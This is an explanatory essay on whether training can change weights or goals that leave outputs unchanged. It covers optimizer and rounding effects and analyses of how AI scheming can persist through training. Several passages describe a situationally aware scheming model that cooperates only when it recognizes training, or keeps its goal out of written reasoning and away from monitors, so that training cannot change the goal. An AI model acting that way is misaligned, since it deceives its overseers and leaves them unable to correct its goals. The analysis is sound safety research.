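|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 99% |
| 0.00000001 | 50% |
| 0.0000000001 | 1% |
| 0 | 0 |

A full step here is a change equal to the learning rate. A gradient of one millionth therefore moves a weight almost as fast as a gradient of 1, but a gradient of exactly zero does not move it.

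Suppose x = 0.000004 in every training context of the small model, and the reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. At a = c = 0, the gradient is 0.25 for a and 0.000001 for c. After 100 plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.001, a would be about 0.025 and c about 0.0000001. With Adam and exact gradients, both would be about 0.1. The Adam-trained policy would then pick action 1 about 60% of the time at x = 3, compared with 52% if x had been exactly 0 in training and c had stayed at 0. A weight that barely affects the outputs during training can therefore change much more under Adam than under plain gradient descent.

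Gradients from samples are noisy, which makes the average step smaller. If the gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ, u is on average roughly μ/√(μ² + σ²), so noise ten times the size of the mean reduces u to about a tenth. But a weight with a small effect on the outputs has both a small μ and a small σ, so its average step can be the same as that of a weight with a large effect.

A weight's updates can even be unusually large when it first becomes active. Miahi and Belilovsky calculated the updates for 100,000 gradients of 10⁻²⁰ followed by gradients of 1. The update peaked at 6.57 times the learning rate on the 12th gradient of 1, because v was still far below the squared gradient.

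The previous section showed that plain gradient descent never moves the parameters along an inert direction. Adam can, because it rescales each parameter's step separately. If x = 2 in every training context, the logit is a + 2c, and raising a by 2 while lowering c by 1 leaves it unchanged. A plain gradient step moves c twice as far as a, so 2a − c stays constant. Adam moves both by about the same amount, so 2a − c changes at every step. Adam is guaranteed not to move the parameters along an inert direction only if every parameter that the direction changes is itself inert.

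### Drift along equally good solutions

Plain gradient descent can also change weights when the average gradient is zero. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well, and noise can push the weights from one of these settings towards another. This movement has a consistent direction, unlike the random walk of a reward-neutral parameter.

A product of two weights is enough to show how. Suppose the output is h·c in every training context, the target y is 1 plus random noise, and the loss is half the squared error. Every pair with h·c = 1 is then equally good. Writing r for the error h·c − y, a step with learning rate η gives

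h ← h − η·r·c

c ← c − η·r·h

Squaring and subtracting the new values gives

new (c² − h²) = (1 − η²·r²) · old (c² − h²)

The terms proportional to r cancel, but the r² term remains and shrinks the difference whether the error is positive or negative. With starting weights h = 0.5 and c = 2, a learning rate of 0.1, and noise of +0.5 or −0.5, the difference after 1,000 steps is on average at most about 8% of its starting value. Both weights end up near 1, although the average gradient was zero at the start and h·c stayed close to 1 on average. Without noise, r would be 0 and neither weight would move.

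In 2020, Blanc and colleagues proved that once a network trained with noisy labels fits the data, the noise drives it towards solutions whose outputs on the training inputs are less sensitive to the weights. In the example, the squared sensitivity is h² + c², which falls from 4.25 to about 2. In 2021, Li, Wang and Arora extended the analysis to other kinds of gradient noise and to longer training, on the order of 1/η² steps. Next-token training can produce this kind of noise even without mislabeled data, because different tokens can follow the same context.

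The drift occurs only if noise in the outputs reaches the weights through the outputs' derivatives and the set of equally good solutions is curved. At any point on the curve h·c = 1, the output's derivative along the curve is zero, so each noisy gradient step is perpendicular to the curve. But the curve bends, so a series of such steps can still end up further along it. With the logit a + c, the equally good solutions form a straight line, and plain gradient steps leave a − c unchanged however noisy they are.

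This kind of drift cannot change a parameter whose value makes no difference to any training output, because the noise never reaches it. An example is c when x = 0.

### Few weights change in reinforcement learning

Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning seem to show that a very large number of weights are inert. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released checkpoints and found that only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% of weights were unchanged.

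Mukherjee and colleagues also looked at intermediate checkpoints from a run with PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method. About 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed but later returned to their starting values, and 20% ended at different values. They described the weights outside the changed set as "effectively inert".

To test this, they repeated the training with those weights frozen. The new model scored 72.2% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 69.8% for the original. This shows that training did not need to update the frozen weights, but a weight can have a nonzero gradient even when updating it is unnecessary. The two models' weights matched to within 0.0001, though this is a loose test for such small updates. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight would need about 100 full steps in one direction to move that far.

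Most of these weights were stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next. When *RL's Razor* (2025) repeated its reinforcement learning in 32-bit precision, performance was identical but the sparsity disappeared.

### Updates lost to rounding

Between 1 and 2, neighboring bfloat16 values are 1/128 apart, so rounding to the nearest value erases an increase of less than 1/256 to a weight stored as 1. The spacing grows with the size of the weight, so the threshold stays roughly 1/256 of the weight's value.

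In the small model, let c = 2 and x = 0.1, and suppose training on a recorded action 1 would raise c to 2.0045. The next bfloat16 value above 2 is about 2.0156, so 2.0045 rounds back to 2. The stored weight stays at 2, just as it would if x were 0 and its gradient were zero.

Miahi and Belilovsky measured both gradients and weights while training five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the parameters had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the weights stayed the same in bfloat16 because the updates were too small. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a typical Adam step can change only weights with magnitudes below about 0.00077, and 95% to 98% of the weights were larger.

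Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same updates to a 30-billion-parameter model in several formats:

| Number format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit, FP16 | 2.43% |
| 16-bit, bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

A change in a 32-bit weight does not by itself prove that the loss gradient for that weight was nonzero, since weight decay and leftover momentum also change weights. Miahi and Belilovsky recorded the gradients directly and used no weight decay, so their measurements show whether the gradient was zero.

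Rounding can destroy an update or only delay it, depending on the training setup. Many systems keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights and make a bfloat16 copy for computation. Small updates then accumulate in the master copy until the rounded value changes. For a weight of 0.01, Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that this takes about 13 typical steps in the same direction. If the only copy is in bfloat16, rounding discards each small update.

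The hidden updates can have a large effect on accuracy. Gao and Gao trained a model on logic puzzles and compared its 32-bit master copy with the bfloat16 copy that generated the training responses. On 64 puzzles, one step raised the accuracy of a 32-bit version from 17% to 84%, while the bfloat16 version stayed at 19% through three steps. They estimate that the policy generating the responses typically lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer.

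They then replaced ordinary rounding with random rounding, which rounds up or down with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the original value, and computed the loss on the rounded copy. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 points across 25 paired runs. If the discarded changes had been only to inert weights, preserving them would not have affected performance.

### Does rounding hide a deeper pattern?

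*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rounding reveals a bias in where reinforcement learning changes the weights. In this account, each update stays small because training uses the model's own outputs, and the structure of the pretrained weights steers the update away from the directions that contribute most to each weight matrix. Rounding hides the smallest changes, which makes the updates look sparse.

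They first counted the unchanged weights again, using a threshold that scales with each weight, since a fixed tolerance can miss changes to small weights. In a set of mostly newer models, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. Raising the learning rate removed most of this sparsity, which they take as evidence against the idea that the unchanged weights had zero gradients.

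Their main evidence for a bias is that different runs change many of the same weights. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. When they rotated or rearranged the weights in two layers without changing what the network computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

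However, rounding could produce at least part of this pattern without any bias in the updates. Small weights have lower rounding thresholds, and runs from the same starting model begin with the same small weights, so even updates of equal size everywhere would change overlapping sets of weights. Rotating a layer alters the sizes of its individual weights and rearranging it moves them, so either could remove the overlap whether rounding or biased updates caused it. Zhu and colleagues themselves found more small weights among the changed ones than chance would predict.

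Single-step rounding also doesn't fully explain why weights stay unchanged over long runs. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.01 would cross the threshold after about 40 full steps in the same direction. With a 32-bit master copy, thousands of steps should change most weights unless the updates are much smaller than full steps or largely cancel. The bias that Zhu and colleagues propose is one possible reason the accumulated changes stay small.

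Another reason is that many weights have little effect on the model's outputs. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) measured this sensitivity with the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which gives each parameter's average squared score. They suggest that sensitivity is often low because a parameter tends to change the logits of likely next tokens by similar amounts. After "She drank a cup of", for example, a parameter that favors liquids might raise the logits of "tea" and "coffee" together and barely change the choice between them.

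Before training, the 1% of parameters with the highest sensitivity included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% of parameters gave 85% of the improvement from training all of them. Low sensitivity limits the expected gradient, but it limits the update less because Adam rescales gradients.

None of these explanations requires the unchanged weights to be inert, and the measured gradients show that most are not. Comparing weights before and after training cannot identify the inert ones, because rounding can hide changes to active weights and weight decay can shrink inert ones. The diagonal of the Fisher matrix is a more direct test, because its entries, computed over all training contexts, are zero only for output-inert parameters.

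## Goals about what happens after the episode

Some arguments about scheming apply the zero-gradient result to goals. A scheming model aims for high reward in training because it expects to gain power for itself or other AI systems later. The argument that training cannot change such a model's long-term goal has four steps:

1. Rewards depend only on what happens within the episode.
2. One component of the model's goal concerns only outcomes after the episode.
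3. Therefore, that component does not change the outputs that training samples.
4. Therefore, it gets no gradient.

Step 4 follows from step 3 if the component has its own parameters. If a goal shares parameters with other behavior, training can still change it through them. But step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is about which events affect the reward, and step 2 is about what the model wants. The goal could still affect what the model does now, because a model that cares about later outcomes may act now to bring them about.

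Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem and wants the problem solved at any time, not only within those five minutes. If it calculates that publicity would help more than its own attempt, it might spend the time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem in the next century. Nothing that happens in the next century can affect the gradient, but the model earns no reward for the letter, so training makes letter-writing less likely and weakens whatever led to it.

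### A conflict in the small model

In the two-parameter policy, step 3 holds when x = 0 in every training context, and c stays at its initial value. If x is instead 1 in half the contexts and −1 in the other half, with a = 2 and c = 1, the policy picks action 1 with probability 95.3% where x = 1 and 73.1% where x = −1.

If action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing, the preference is costly. The expected reward is 0.842, compared with 0.881 if c were 0. The derivative of the expected reward for c is

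½ × 0.953 × 0.047 − ½ × 0.731 × 0.269 ≈ −0.076

so training lowers c. After 1,000 exact gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, c is about 0.10 and a is about 4.66. In a deployment context with x = −3, the probability of action 1 has gone from 27% to 98.7%. Training has removed most of the policy's concern for later outcomes without any of those outcomes affecting a reward.

The table shows how the result depends on which action earns the reward, with a = 2 and c = 1 in every row.

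| Rewarded action | x in training | Derivative for a | Derivative for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| action 1 | 0 | 0.105 | 0 |
| action 1 | 1 or −1 | 0.121 | −0.076 |
| whichever is better for later outcomes | 1 or −1 | −0.076 | 0.121 |
| whichever is worse for later outcomes | 1 or −1 | 0.076 | −0.121 |

In the third row, training strengthens the preference. It would also create one in a policy that starts with a = c = 0, where the derivative for c is 0.25. Carlsmith describes a realistic version, in which a company wants a model to pursue long-term profit and immediately rewards it for actions that seem likely to increase that profit. If the company judges these actions well enough, the policy with the highest reward may be one that aims at long-term profit. He adds that a policy with a long-term goal could get more reward for an unrelated reason, such as the goal being simpler and leaving more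 of the network's capacity for the task.

### Written reasoning is also an output

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. They sample this text too, and training usually gives the reasoning tokens the same advantage as the answer tokens. Two models can therefore take the same actions but differ in their sampled outputs, because they write different reasons for those actions.

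Suppose a model writes either "paperclips" or "staples" as its reason for doing a task well, and picks "paperclips" with probability q = sigmoid(g). If it does the task equally well either way, g is reward-neutral. But if writing "paperclips" lowers the success rate by one percentage point, the derivative of expected reward with respect to g at q = 0.5 is 0.25 × (−0.01) = −0.0025, so training slowly shifts the model toward "staples".

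A length penalty would have a similar effect on a model that writes long passages about its future plans, and so would a monitor that lowers the reward for certain statements in the reasoning. For step 3 to hold, the goal must not affect the written reasoning at all, even by slightly changing the probability of a word. A model might meet this condition if it reasons about the goal only internally, or if it has learned to write the same text whatever its goal.

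### Where the episode ends

Step 1 can fail too, because what a developer calls an episode may not match the incentivized episode, the period whose consequences affect the gradient. Carlsmith calls the developer's unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, the "intuitive episode". If training ran from January 1 to July 1, 2023, the incentivized episode could last at most six months, because nothing later could affect the gradient. It could also be much shorter, or still longer than a single conversation. For example, Carlsmith warns against treating each token of a language model's output as an episode, since training also encourages computations at one position that help predict later tokens.

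An early experiment tested whether training makes an agent give up reward now for more reward later when the algorithm is supposed to ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
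| defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but costs 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The policy had a single parameter, which set the probability p of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero, so each action got credit only for its immediate reward. The policy almost always learned to defect.

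This follows from the update formula. If the agent cooperated in the previous round, its reward is 1 higher whichever action it takes now. This extra reward does not depend on the current action, so, like a baseline, it does not affect the average update. The remaining derivative is 0.5·p(1 − p), which raises the probability of defecting. The derivative of the long-run average reward has the same size but the opposite sign.

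This also settles Carlsmith's doubt about whether an agent that unexpectedly finds itself in a good episode would reinforce the policy that got it there. For this algorithm, the surprise makes individual updates larger, but the extra part averages to zero.

### Selection outside the gradient

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still used REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, but large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that had cooperated in earlier rounds tended to have a higher reward when the learners were compared, so its parameters were more likely to be copied.

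Surprisingly, this happened even when agents were compared after every step, which gave selection no longer a time horizon than the learners had. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round and is benefiting from it. In support of this, they found that Q-learning could cooperate without any population. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. An agent that mostly repeats itself mostly gets 0 for repeated cooperation and −0.5 for repeated defection, which can make cooperation look as good as defection. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. In another set of five runs, which Carlsmith reproduces, two did.

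Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the level without population-based training, except in small populations with very frequent comparisons, where it still reached 20%. The method did not work well in their more complex simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made it change its users' interests more.

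These agents were far too simple to have goals about the future. The experiments mainly serve as a check on step 1, because they show that the same reward function can encourage different time horizons under different algorithms. Developers of language models also select outside the gradient when they compare several trained models and release one. The two copies of the small policy described earlier differ only in whether c is 2 or −2. A test at x = 3 would reveal the difference, and choosing one copy after that test would select for its value of c. Carlsmith expects that such outer loops will usually exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent.

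### A dispute about direct pressure

A comment on Carlsmith's page calls the concept of the incentivized episode "confused". The commenter says the definition identifies which events cause the updates, but Carlsmith also uses it to conclude which events training encourages a model to care about, and these can differ. If a developer could read a model's goals from its activations and rewarded signs of concern for the distant future, training would directly push the model towards a long-term goal, even though that goal would lie outside the episode by Carlsmith's definition. The commenter would prefer the name "incentivizing episode" and argues that what matters is how reliably a long-term goal correlates with reward.

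The small model supports this objection. When training rewards the action that is better for later outcomes, the derivative for c is 0.121, the same size as the derivative for a when training always rewards action 1. Calling the pressure on c indirect would not make it weaker. Carlsmith partly agrees, accepting that "direct pressure" is the more natural description when a long-term goal earns more reward. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because the gradients respond only to events within the episode. Both sides can therefore accept that training may strengthen a long-term goal, and they differ mainly over how to describe it.

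The commenter's example works only if the developer differentiates the measure of the activations. REINFORCE treats the reward as a constant, so rewarding a model for its activations would not by itself change a parameter that does not affect sampled outputs.

### Training a long-term goal out

A developer can also create conflicts deliberately. Carlsmith suggests doing this with a model that was trained to collect gold coins and has come to want as many as possible over all time. The developer offers the model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, then penalizes it for choosing the later coins. In the small model, this means adding contexts where x is not 0. With a = 2, c = 1 and only action 1 rewarded, setting x to −1 in 10% of the contexts and 0 in the rest changes the derivative for c from 0 to about −0.020.

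Even without such tests, Carlsmith expects some pressure against these goals, because a model that puts effort into later outcomes has less left for the task. Whether that pressure is enough depends partly on how much "slack" training allows, meaning how far a model can fall short of the maximum reward and still keep its goals.

He also gives a reason to expect long-term goals. A goal such as "solve this problem" has no time limit unless something adds one. Early in training, a model may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, which do not correspond neatly to the calendar time that defines the episode. Limiting its goals to the episode could therefore take extra training.

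Adversarial training works less well once the model has situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is in training and how training works. A scheming model might then take the coins now because refusing them would lead training to change its goal. In the small model, this would be a policy that ignores x whenever it recognizes a training context. The sampled actions then no longer show the conflict between c and the reward, so the gradient that would have lowered c disappears. But the model must recognize these contexts reliably, because if it acts on c in even a few of them, training can penalize it there.

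Carlsmith also considers whether training might create a long-term goal because scheming earns more reward than the model's current behavior. Gradient descent can do this only if small changes in that direction already increase the reward. Extending the time horizon of a model's curiosity by a few minutes, for example, might not lead it to scheme. In that case the gradient would be zero, even if a much longer horizon would earn more reward. Carlsmith does not rule this path out, because networks have so many parameters that intuitions about which small changes are available can easily be wrong.

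### When different goals lead to the same behavior

Some writers go further and claim that the goals of any sufficiently capable system receive no gradient. In their view, a capable model that knows it is in training will try to maximize reward whatever its ultimate goal, because otherwise training would change the model. A model with the goal of making paperclips would then behave identically to one with a different goal, and training would improve their abilities while leaving their goals to chance.

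An extension of the small model shows which part of this claim holds. Suppose a model wants paperclips with strength g₁ and staples with strength g₂, and earns reward in training so that it can pursue both afterwards. Let the logit of the rewarded action be the overall strength of these desires:

z = √(g₁² + g₂²)

With g₁ = 1.6 and g₂ = 1.2, the logit is 2 and the model picks the rewarded action 88% of the time. If that action earns 1 and the other earns 0, the derivatives are 0.084 for g₁ and 0.063 for g₂. Both are positive, so training strengthens both goals, because a model that cares more about the future tries harder to earn reward now. The inert direction trades paperclips for staples while keeping the overall strength the same, so a model with g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 2 would behave identically in training.

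Training therefore does not favor either goal over the other, but it does favor having a strong goal of this kind. The zero-gradient claim holds for changes to a model's goal that leave every sampled output the same. It does not cover the strength of the goal or goals that appear in the written reasoning, and it fails for a goal that sometimes makes the model more likely to stop cooperating during training.

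The behavioral selection model, a framework for predicting an AI system's motivations, explains the same pressure in causal terms. It treats a motivation as a pattern in the network that influences actions, and asks how much those actions cause the motivation to gain influence over the model's behavior in deployment. Three kinds of motivation can do equally well by this standard:

- A model can want reward, or something closely connected to it, for its own sake.
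- It can scheme, seeking influence in deployment because that would help it achieve a long-term goal.
- It can have a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that together produce the most highly rewarded behavior.

The long-term outcome a schemer wants is a consequence of being selected, not a cause. The goal can still gain influence because it leads the model to take actions that training reinforces, which is also why training increases g₁ and g₂ in the example. All three kinds of model may behave identically in training, so predicting which one will emerge requires considering other factors, including what the model learned in pretraining, how simple each motivation is to represent, and how many different goals of each kind there are.

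The framework also includes selection by developers, who may test a model before release and retrain it if they dislike the result. A model that openly seeks reward could fail a test that offers a high reward for harmful behavior, whereas a schemer that wants to be deployed might decline the offer. A 2026 follow-up to the original account emphasized that motives matter even when they make no difference in training, because they can lead to very different behavior in deployment. It also acknowledged that the framework leaves out the model's own reflection on what it wants, which may be a dominant influence.

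### Whether an unpressured goal stays put

If training does not favor one long-term goal over another, a scheming model's goal might stay the same or gradually change. Carlsmith uses the term "crystallization hypothesis" for the idea that a model's goal essentially stops changing once the model starts aiming for reward as a strategy. On this view, the goal already directs the model's abilities towards the best target, so changing it would direct them towards something worse, and training can improve only the abilities.

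This reasoning depends on the goal being at a peak, where any change lowers the reward and training reverses the change. Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that the goal may instead lie on a plateau. If wanting paperclips and wanting staples both lead a model to seek reward, then changing one into the other does not lower the reward, and training will not reverse the change. The content of the goal could "float around" among all the goals that motivate scheming.

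But a plateau does not itself move the goal. In the example with g₁ and g₂, each plain policy-gradient update changes both in proportion to their current values. With g₁ = 1.6 and g₂ = 1.2, the ratio therefore stays at 4 to 3, however noisy the samples are. Something else has to change it:

| Influence | Effect on the ratio of g₁ to g₂ |
|---|---|
| plain policy gradient | none |
| weight decay at the same rate for both | none |
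| Adam, after raising both by 1 | falls from 1.33 to 1.18 |
| a penalty of 2g₁² + g₂² | falls as staples replace paperclips |

In the last row, the network needs larger weights to store a desire for paperclips than one for staples. If the overall strength stays at 2, replacing all the desire for paperclips with desire for staples lowers the penalty from 6.56 to 4 without changing any output in training. Carlsmith mentions regularization, the general term for such penalties, as one way training might influence a floating goal.

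Floating could also undermine the reason for scheming. If a model whose goal is to make paperclips expects training to change that goal to making staples, earning reward no longer protects its goal, and it may stop trying to earn it. But the staple version would face the same problem. If it also stopped trying, it would earn less reward, so training would not favor it, and scheming might protect the paperclip goal after all. Carlsmith does not resolve this loop, but he guesses that a model that expected such a change would not scheme unless different versions of the model could cooperate in some way. Small changes may matter less, since a model whose goal is to make paperclips might accept a change to making blue paperclips.

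He doubts crystallization mainly because a network may not store its goals separately from its abilities. He imagines accepting billions of dollars for charity in return for stacking bricks in a desert for a million years, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at it. Trying his best might not protect his altruism. He might come to love well-stacked bricks, because his skill and his values could depend on the same habits of attention and feeling. If a network works this way, updates that improve a skill also change the goal through shared parameters, even when the goal makes no difference to the outputs.

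A schemer may also earn less reward than a model with a simpler motivation, because it has to think about the training process, work out that cooperation serves its goal, and check whether it is time to stop cooperating. If this reduces its reward even slightly, reward depends on the model's goal, and the gradient can favor a model motivated to do the task for its own sake.

### Goals that survive a second round of training

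*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether goals persist when later training does not use them. Brown and Young used PPO to train agents to find colored shapes in small mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. They trained 12 agents on a single goal, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each on a second goal, which produced 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Further training runs with a second, unrewarded object in the maze brought the total to 298 agents.

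They then put each agent in new mazes that contained two objects and recorded which object it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The agents had never had to choose between most of these objects during training, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, a single score per object predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit.

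Agents often kept preferences from the first training stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Two-stage agents had much higher preference scores for features found only in their first goal than comparable agents whose first goal lacked those features. The second stage had not tested these preferences, because its mazes contained no blue diamonds.

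To explain the results, Brown and Young developed "latent policy gradients", which simulate training in a model with ten parameters, one for each color and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million. The value v of an object is a weighted sum of these parameters, and the agent reaches a lone goal with probability sigmoid(v). Training increases this probability plus τ times its entropy, so the gradient is

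(1 − τ·v)·p(1 − p)·Sᵀφ

where p is the probability of reaching the goal, φ lists the goal's features and S is a matrix that describes how training on one feature affects the others. Training stops when v = 1/τ. With the fitted value of τ, this is about 1.4, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

In the simplest case, features do not affect each other and all learn equally fast. Starting from zero, the parameters would then end at these values:

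| Training goals | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the parameters for blue and diamond get no gradient in the second stage, so they keep their values, as c does when x = 0. In the third row, the agent already values red when it starts on the red cross, so it has less to learn about crosses. Brown and Young observed both patterns. Agents whose two goals shared a feature came to value that feature more, and valued the new feature of the second goal less than other agents did.

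In the fitted version, features affect each other, so training can still change old preferences. Each unit of value that training adds to a red cross lowers the value of a blue diamond by about 0.08. There is even less reason to expect exactly zero change in the real networks, because their policy and value function share most of their layers. The second stage can therefore change the features that the old preferences depend on.

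With 57 fitted constants shared by all the agents, the method predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs with a clear preference. A version that used only the last stage reached 77%, which supports the finding that earlier goals persist. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that treated both as simultaneous reached 87%. However, Brown and Young found clear effects of order when the two goals shared a feature.

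The method also predicts what happens if the second stage includes the old goal as an unrewarded distraction, which is the maze equivalent of offering gold coins now or later. The gradient then has an extra term that lowers the value of the distracting object's features in proportion to how often the agent chooses that object. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents trained without distractions, it predicted the preferences of agents trained with distractions almost as well as when fitted to all the data.

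The study used one network design, one algorithm and one random seed per agent. Every goal was an object an agent could reach within a 200-step episode, and the agents were not known to understand their training. The results therefore bear on whether an unused goal can survive further training, but not on whether a model can protect a goal by behaving well.
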